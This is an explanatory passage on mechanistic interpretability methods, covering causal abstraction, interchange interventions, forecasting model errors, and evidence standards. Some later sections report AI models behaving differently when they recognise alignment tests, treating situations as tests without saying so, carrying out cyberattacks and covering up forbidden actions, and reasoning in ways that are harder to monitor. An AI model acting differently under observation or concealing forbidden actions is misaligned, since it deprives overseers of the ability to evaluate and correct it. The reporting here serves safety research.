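4. Look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finding the largest one exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time.
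5. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Their first test used GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are each a comparison between two tokens. The trained model was right 99.7% of the time. They started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found this answer at one location in layer 7, well before the end of the computation, with an IIA of about 78%.

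The inputs fell into two buckets. In one, "o1 AND o2" was false, and in the other it was true. This is what we would expect if the location contained only o3. A swap would then change o3 but leave "o1 AND o2" as it was in the base input:

| "o1 AND o2" in the base | "o1 AND o2" in the source | Network's output after the swap | Predicted output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | o3 of the source | o3 of the source | Always |
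| True | True | True | True | Always |
| True | False | True | o3 of the source | Half the time |
| False | True | o3 of the source | True | Half the time |

Each comparison is true half the time, so "o1 AND o2" is true for a quarter of the inputs. The four rows then give an expected IIA of 81%, close to the 78% that DAS found. The algorithm was missing a variable, which is enough to explain most of the shortfall from 100% without noise.

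Li and colleagues added "o1 AND o2" to the algorithm and repeated the procedure. They found one location where the new variable matched almost perfectly and an earlier one where it matched only in part. The buckets at the earlier location differed in o1, which completed the formula (o1 AND o2) OR o3. The result also favours this formula over its logical equivalent, (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which would need different intermediate values.

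Someone has to recognise what the inputs in a bucket have in common, and this was easier because the researchers already knew the formula. For a task that nobody fully understands, the procedure would still produce buckets, but it might not be obvious what the missing variable represents.

### Who loves which food

A language model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" has to keep track of who loves what. Earlier research suggested that it does this by position. To answer what Tim loves, the model would identify Tim's group as the fourth and then retrieve the food or drink from that group.

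*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares this with two other methods. The model could store the name "Tim" and look for the food that goes with it, or it could store a pointer to the answer, "tea". The paper uses swaps designed so that the three methods would give different answers. In one example, the base is the sentence above with the question about Tim. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?".

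| What the swap copies | Value from the source | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| The position | Second group | Jam |
| The name in the question | Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |

With 20 groups, the position predicted the answer well for the first and last groups but only about 20% of the time for those in the middle. Many of the misses were near the predicted position, so the position signal becomes blurred in the middle rather than vanishing. The name and the pointer then help to pick out the exact item. The pointer is useful because the model can attend only to earlier words. When it reads "Tim", it has not yet seen "tea", so it can't store the food with the name.

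Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three methods in one causal model. It gives each group i the score

score(i) = w(pos) × bell curve around the position + w(name), if i contains the name + w(pointer), if i contains the pointer's target.

The width of the bell curve depends on the position, and the other two weights depend on the group. After swaps in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the combined model's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using the position alone gave 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The old account fit only moderately because the position variable is blurred and because the account left out two other variables.

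Li and colleagues applied their procedure to the position account, using ten groups and the same model. Only 24% of all input pairs were connected. The good bucket contained mainly questions about the first three groups or the last, and the other bucket contained mainly questions about the six in between. A simple rule based on these positions selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 98%, but its rule is much harder to state.

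### English, Spanish and everything else

In the third test, which was about facts, Li and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that holds a city's language but not other facts about it, such as its country or time zone. They trained a version of DAS to change the language without changing the other facts, but its IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. However, the procedure found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

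If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, or both Spanish-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing, so a direction that the model doesn't use at all would pass every such test. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that the variable works for English and Spanish. Such pairs could also account for the overall score. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, pairs within these two languages would make up about 10% of all pairs, roughly the share that the graph connects. Li and colleagues say that the variable fails to carry a language from one city to another, and they read the buckets as a diagnosis of that failure.

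A bucket is good evidence for an algorithm only if many of the swaps inside it should change the output. The position bucket meets this condition, because moving from the first group to the last changes the answer. In the logic task, only one of the two buckets meets it. The other fails because the output is true whenever "o1 AND o2" is true, so no swap within that bucket could reveal an error.

### Combining several algorithms

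If one algorithm fits some inputs and another fits the rest, we can join them into one causal model that first checks the input and then uses the matching algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third fitted better than those that use another order, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But no algorithm with a meaningful intermediate step was fully accurate in those layers.

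A combined model might say that the network has already added the first two numbers for some inputs but still keeps them apart for others. For each candidate algorithm, the method ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed, then collects as many as it can while keeping the average accuracy above a chosen threshold. The algorithm with the largest set gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the remaining inputs and algorithms. Any inputs left over go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in a single step. This algorithm is always accurate but explains nothing, so

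coverage = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial algorithm / all inputs).

Coverage falls as the required accuracy rises, and a single IIA score gives only one point on this tradeoff. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, single algorithms covered all the expressions, and combining them did not increase coverage.

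These figures make the combined models look somewhat better than they are, because the method uses the results of the swaps to assign inputs to algorithms, and then counts only swaps between inputs in the same set. A combined model is more convincing if a rule can assign new inputs to algorithms before any swaps are tested, as the classifiers in the bucketing procedure do.

### When special cases become a list

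With enough special cases, we can make any explanation fit. In the extreme, every input has its own rule, and the algorithm is just a list of inputs and outputs again. Coverage and accuracy alone can't prevent this. If a set contains one input, the only possible swap is between that input and itself, which always succeeds. By adding enough algorithms and sets, we could therefore reach 100% coverage and accuracy without learning anything about the network.

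We also have to count the length of the explanation, including the rule that assigns inputs to cases. By this standard, the combined model of "who loves what" does well. For 20 groups, its formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 weights each for the name and the pointer, one for the position, and three for the width of the curve. The researchers fitted these numbers on part of a set of 8,000 probability distributions and tested them on another part.

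The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama3-8B is a harder case. It has 3,200 neurons for each operation, far more than anyone would want to read. But they studied problems in which neither the numbers nor the result exceeds 1,000, and there are 501,501 such problems for addition alone. The bag is much shorter than a list of those problems, and each neuron helps with many of them, so Nikankin and colleagues are right that it isn't memorisation in the ordinary sense.

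A procedure that relies on a long table can still be an algorithm. The schoolbook method of addition uses a memorised table of 100 sums of single digits, but that table doesn't grow when the numbers get longer. Some of the heuristics, such as a rule about the last digit, also work for numbers of any size. But a model that relied on rules for particular ranges, such as results between 150 and 180, would need new ones to handle larger numbers.

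This suggests checking whether the network uses each special case elsewhere. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B pass this test because the same set helps add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, whereas a separate rule for "six months after August" would fail it.

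## Predicting new behaviour, and the use of algorithmic explanations in large models

Geiger and colleagues prefer variables native to a network partly because they hope such variables will predict what it does with new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took tasks whose mechanism researchers already knew, at least in part, and changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. Then they used the mechanism to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

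### Forecasting a model's mistakes

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The indirect-object sentences and PriceTag, the price comparison from the Alpaca experiment, have well-understood mechanisms. Researchers know less about how models do the other three tasks. RAVEL asks for facts about things such as cities, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and UnlearnHP tests whether a model follows an instruction. The only usable mechanism for MMLU was the one for picking an option, which is the same in every subject.

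Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores the algorithm's variable.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the variable's activations.
3. Copy them into the model's runs on k other prompts, all of which it is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts:

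score = swaps that give the predicted output / k.

Suppose the model completes a new sentence with the second of two names. If it used the usual mechanism, copying its position signal into other sentences should make it choose the second name there too. If these swaps usually work, the method predicts that the original answer is right. If they work only occasionally, the model probably didn't compute the position variable properly, and the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

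For the indirect-object task, the method can take the expected position from either the model's answer to the new prompt or the prompt itself. Only the first fully counts as a forecast, because anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right name.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations that store it, and uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value as the score.

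Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't use the mechanism. One uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token. They measured how often each method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method would score 1.

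On ordinary prompts, knowing the mechanism made little difference. Counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect on the indirect-object task (0.999, against 0.935 for the model's own confidence), but the probe did better on PriceTag and UnlearnHP, and confidence did better on MMLU. The differences were larger on altered prompts:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
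|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, other worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and it raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Without a mechanism, predictions can fail when the inputs change. The probe's score on price comparisons fell from 0.96 in dollars to 0.63 when the currency changed. On reworded indirect-object sentences, its score fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

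Counterfactual simulation and the probe differ in method as well as in the activations they read, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of knowing the mechanism. A fairer comparison trains the same kind of probe on different activations. With names from another language, a probe on the activations that store the variable scored 0.81, compared with 0.61 at the last token and 0.54 on activations unrelated to the variable. On MMLU with distracting text, all three probes scored about 0.69. As defenders of mechanistic explanations would expect, knowing the mechanism therefore helped most where researchers understood it best.

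### Where the forecasts fail

The result of counterfactual simulation for prices depends on whether the researcher specifies which words in the output count as the answer. When the method uses the first few tokens instead, its score with the new currency falls from 0.86 to 0.62, no better than the model's confidence. Knowing where the answer is isn't enough by itself, since the model's confidence in just the answer tokens scored 0.54. Value probing was unreliable, scoring 0.60 on ordinary RAVEL prompts and 0.61 on the foreign names.

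Variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but some activations in early layers had a high IIA and predicted this poorly. Huang and colleagues think that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two locations for a variable have a similar IIA, researchers should choose the one that better predicts mistakes.

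These forecasts are also weaker than the ones that make an algorithm attractive, which don't require running the network. Counterfactual simulation requires running the network on the new prompt and k more times, and it estimates only whether the answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be. It provides no guarantee, unlike a compact proof, but it is evidence that a mechanism found on one set of prompts can help predict behaviour on another, which was in some doubt.

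### When two inputs always agree

An explanation can pass every test on one set of inputs and fail on another. In a simple example, a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. A hidden neuron X3 copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. But X1 and X2 are always equal in the test data, so the only test inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In the proposed algorithm, Y1 sets Y2, and Y2 sets the output. Someone assigns Y1 to X2, the input that does nothing, and assigns Y2 to X3.

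| Run | X2, X3 and output in the network | Y1, Y2 and output in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0), with X3 set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1), with X3 set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not in the test data | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows match, as do all other interventions on X3, so the algorithm is a valid abstraction of the network on the test data. But it identifies the wrong input as the cause. On (1, 0), it predicts 0, while the network outputs 1.

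One could reply that the abstraction is valid for inputs on which X1 equals X2, and should be stated with that condition. Networks do learn shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, and explanations of typical behaviour would be impossible if a contrived exception could refute them. No test on a limited set of inputs could rule out exceptions on other inputs. Suppose a network has passed a test on n inputs, and each input has a serial number that the network ignores. A second network could behave identically for serial numbers up to n but add 1 to its output for all later ones. Both networks would pass the same tests, so only an assumption about what networks are like can justify a prediction for input n + 1.

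With the condition attached, as this reply proposes, the algorithm predicts the output correctly for every input it covers, but its explanation is still wrong. It gives X2 as the cause of the output on (1, 1), which is false even there. Someone who trusted the explanation and tried to change the output by changing X2 would not succeed.

In a network this small, we could find the mistake by checking for a path from X2 to the output. This check helps less in a transformer, where nearly every component has some path to every later one. In practice, we can separate the inputs that agree by changing one and keeping the others fixed, as Huang and colleagues did when they changed the currency but kept the prices the same. This works only for coincidences that someone has thought of.

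### Three kinds of evidence

Joshi and colleagues see the same difficulty throughout the field. In their example, sentiment and topic always change together in a data set, so no method can find a separate variable for sentiment, however well it performs. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

To show how far a claim goes beyond its evidence, they use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs:

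- **Association:** does A go together with B?
- **Intervention:** does changing A change B?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular occasion, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often make such claims. For example, a sparse autoencoder shows that a few features at a time are enough to reconstruct a model's activations. This is an association, and it doesn't establish that no other features would work or that the model uses these ones. Researchers usually test a language model's description of a feature by checking whether it predicts which texts activate that feature. This is also an association, and such descriptions can score well even on random structure. Circuit discovery reaches the second rung because it involves interventions.

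The third rung matters most after an accident. If a user has tricked a model into helping with something harmful, investigators want to know what change inside the model would have made it refuse that prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider most such counterfactual claims unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because anyone with a network's weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", are harder to check because we first need to know which activations amount to recognising harm.

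*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. The paper reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

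Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, the circuits EAP-IG found changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that define the behaviour. The paper looks for circuits that provably stay the same under limited changes to the examples used to find them.

### How hard circuits are to find

Searching for a network's circuits may take too much computation, even with good evidence for each claim about them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites a result by Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that finding the smallest circuit for a task is computationally intractable. Broadly, this means that every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

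The indirect-object circuit, for example, contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads from 144, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 900 billion years. This counts only heads, not the connections between them, which are far more numerous.

Intractability in the worst case means that no fast method works for every possible network, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold. The networks that training produces may be easier. Researchers also have little need for the very smallest circuit, because many different circuits can serve equally well. The result is therefore more a reason to distrust any claim that a fast search has found *the* minimal circuit than a reason to give up. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* gives every connection a number instead of marking it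 as in or out, which avoids having to choose a cutoff for keeping a connection.

### Two laboratories change course

The obstacles have led some of the largest research groups to change their goals. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", including its own.

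Several of its reasons will be familiar. Models compensate for ablated parts, which makes the results of causal experiments harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". The behaviour that now matters most involves large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, so researchers have much more computation to explain than when a model completes one sentence.

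The team now starts from a practical problem and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test that can be run on today's models and that tracks the real goal. The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic found that it no longer misbehaved in alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a vector representing being tested from the model's activations, and it misbehaved again in about 8% of cases. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nobody understood in detail how the model detected a test or what it did with the information.

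This is a strong example of useful work that doesn't identify an algorithm. It makes a second-rung claim, that subtracting the vector changes behaviour on these tests. The DeepMind team notes that it is difficult to tell whether such a change is a side effect of the intervention, and a better account of the mechanism would help with that.

The team's results with sparse autoencoders are less encouraging for the ambitious programme. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Huang and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, though they started from a known algorithm and used interventions to locate its variables, whereas an autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing activations. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that an interpretable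 feature isn't enough and that it helps to know what the model uses the feature for.

Google DeepMind doesn't think a near-complete understanding is necessary to have a significant impact on safety. The team allows that the search for one might succeed with more time and investment. It describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", to be judged like everything else by its results on practical tasks.

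Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

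Another reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, while people who monitor models have so far relied heavily on reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. These questions are on the highest rung of the ladder because they concern causes on particular occasions, and the team needs answers before anyone has a full account of the mechanism.

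### Activations turned into text

One of these translation tools shows the uses and limits of a partial explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Both models receive a larger reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original vector.

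During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because training rewards a description for letting the second model rebuild the vector, not directly for being true or readable.

Like a probe, an accurate description shows what information an activation contains but not whether the network uses it. This may be enough for a monitor, since a warning is useful whether or not the information behind it affected the network's behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Descriptions are also a good source of hypotheses about why a model did something, but testing those hypotheses requires an intervention.

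### The case for a full account

Objections to DeepMind's change of course also apply to Anthropic's. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one commenter argued that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what their theories would do for the world, least of all within ten years. The commenter's wider complaint, that AI safety researchers have stopped trying to solve the whole problem, was aimed mostly at other kinds of work. Another commenter replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from small steps. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thought its disappointments had been entirely foreseeable.

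The argument from Newton is hard to assess, because people remember the curiosity that proved useful. Evidence that full understanding is nearer than the pessimists think is a more useful defence, and Cammarata offers some in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to build the earlier case that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay argues that this case rested on a misreading.

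One piece of evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. "It's the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand," he writes. In smaller versions, a neuron for cars in general replaced several for particular kinds of car, and neurons still didn't mix unrelated things.

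Results for language models were similar. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed them from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

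If this holds up, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of substitute networks, which introduce errors. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it and on what counts as one job. Describing neurons is also only the first step towards finding an algorithm. Most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons had simple descriptions too, and researchers still disagreed about whether the neurons together implemented an algorithm.

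Researchers can also train networks to be readable. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers while holding most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the remaining circuits were small enough for a person to follow. Unlike interchange intervention training, this method doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm beforehand, but in both cases the network being explained was built for the purpose. The DeepMind team sees "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for the most advanced models. If they are right, sparse networks may be most useful for learning what algorithms look like and for testing methods before using them on ordinary models.

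### Agents that run the experiments

Much of the pessimism is based on the assumption that people do the work by hand, and no team could find circuits that way for every behaviour of a modern model. AI agents can propose a hypothesis, test it and revise it thousands of times. Cammarata expects research on neurons to proceed "at agentic scale", and DeepMind's team counts automating investigations among the field's successes.

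*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, used agents to write descriptions of neurons. Tests of these descriptions included simulating a neuron's activations from its description and composing new inputs for it. Composing inputs is the more demanding test because the description has to work on text that nobody chose in advance, but it still tests only what activates the neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

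Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents that could read activations as text did better than agents without this tool, and could succeed without the data that had caused the problem. Since the researchers had planted the fault, they knew the right answer, and an agent couldn't score well by reciting a famous paper, as GPT-5 did with the indirect-object circuit.

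Neither experiment required an agent to produce an algorithm. Huang and colleagues sketch a possible way to obtain one by combining steps that already exist separately. An automated method describes a group of activations in words, and the description becomes a small causal model in which the input determines a concept and the concept determines the output. Interchange interventions then test whether the network follows this causal model, and counterfactual simulation tests whether the causal model predicts the network's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts.

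Automation also worsens the problem illustrated by the salmon. If an agent tries 10,000 false hypotheses with a test that wrongly accepts 5% of them, about 500 will pass. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an agent can produce partial or incorrect explanations much faster than a person can check them. Stricter thresholds help, and so does a final test on prompts the agent has never seen. This test is most informative when the new prompts separate things that always occurred together in the old ones. For example, if every price in the old prompts had a dollar sign, the new prompts could give prices in another currency.
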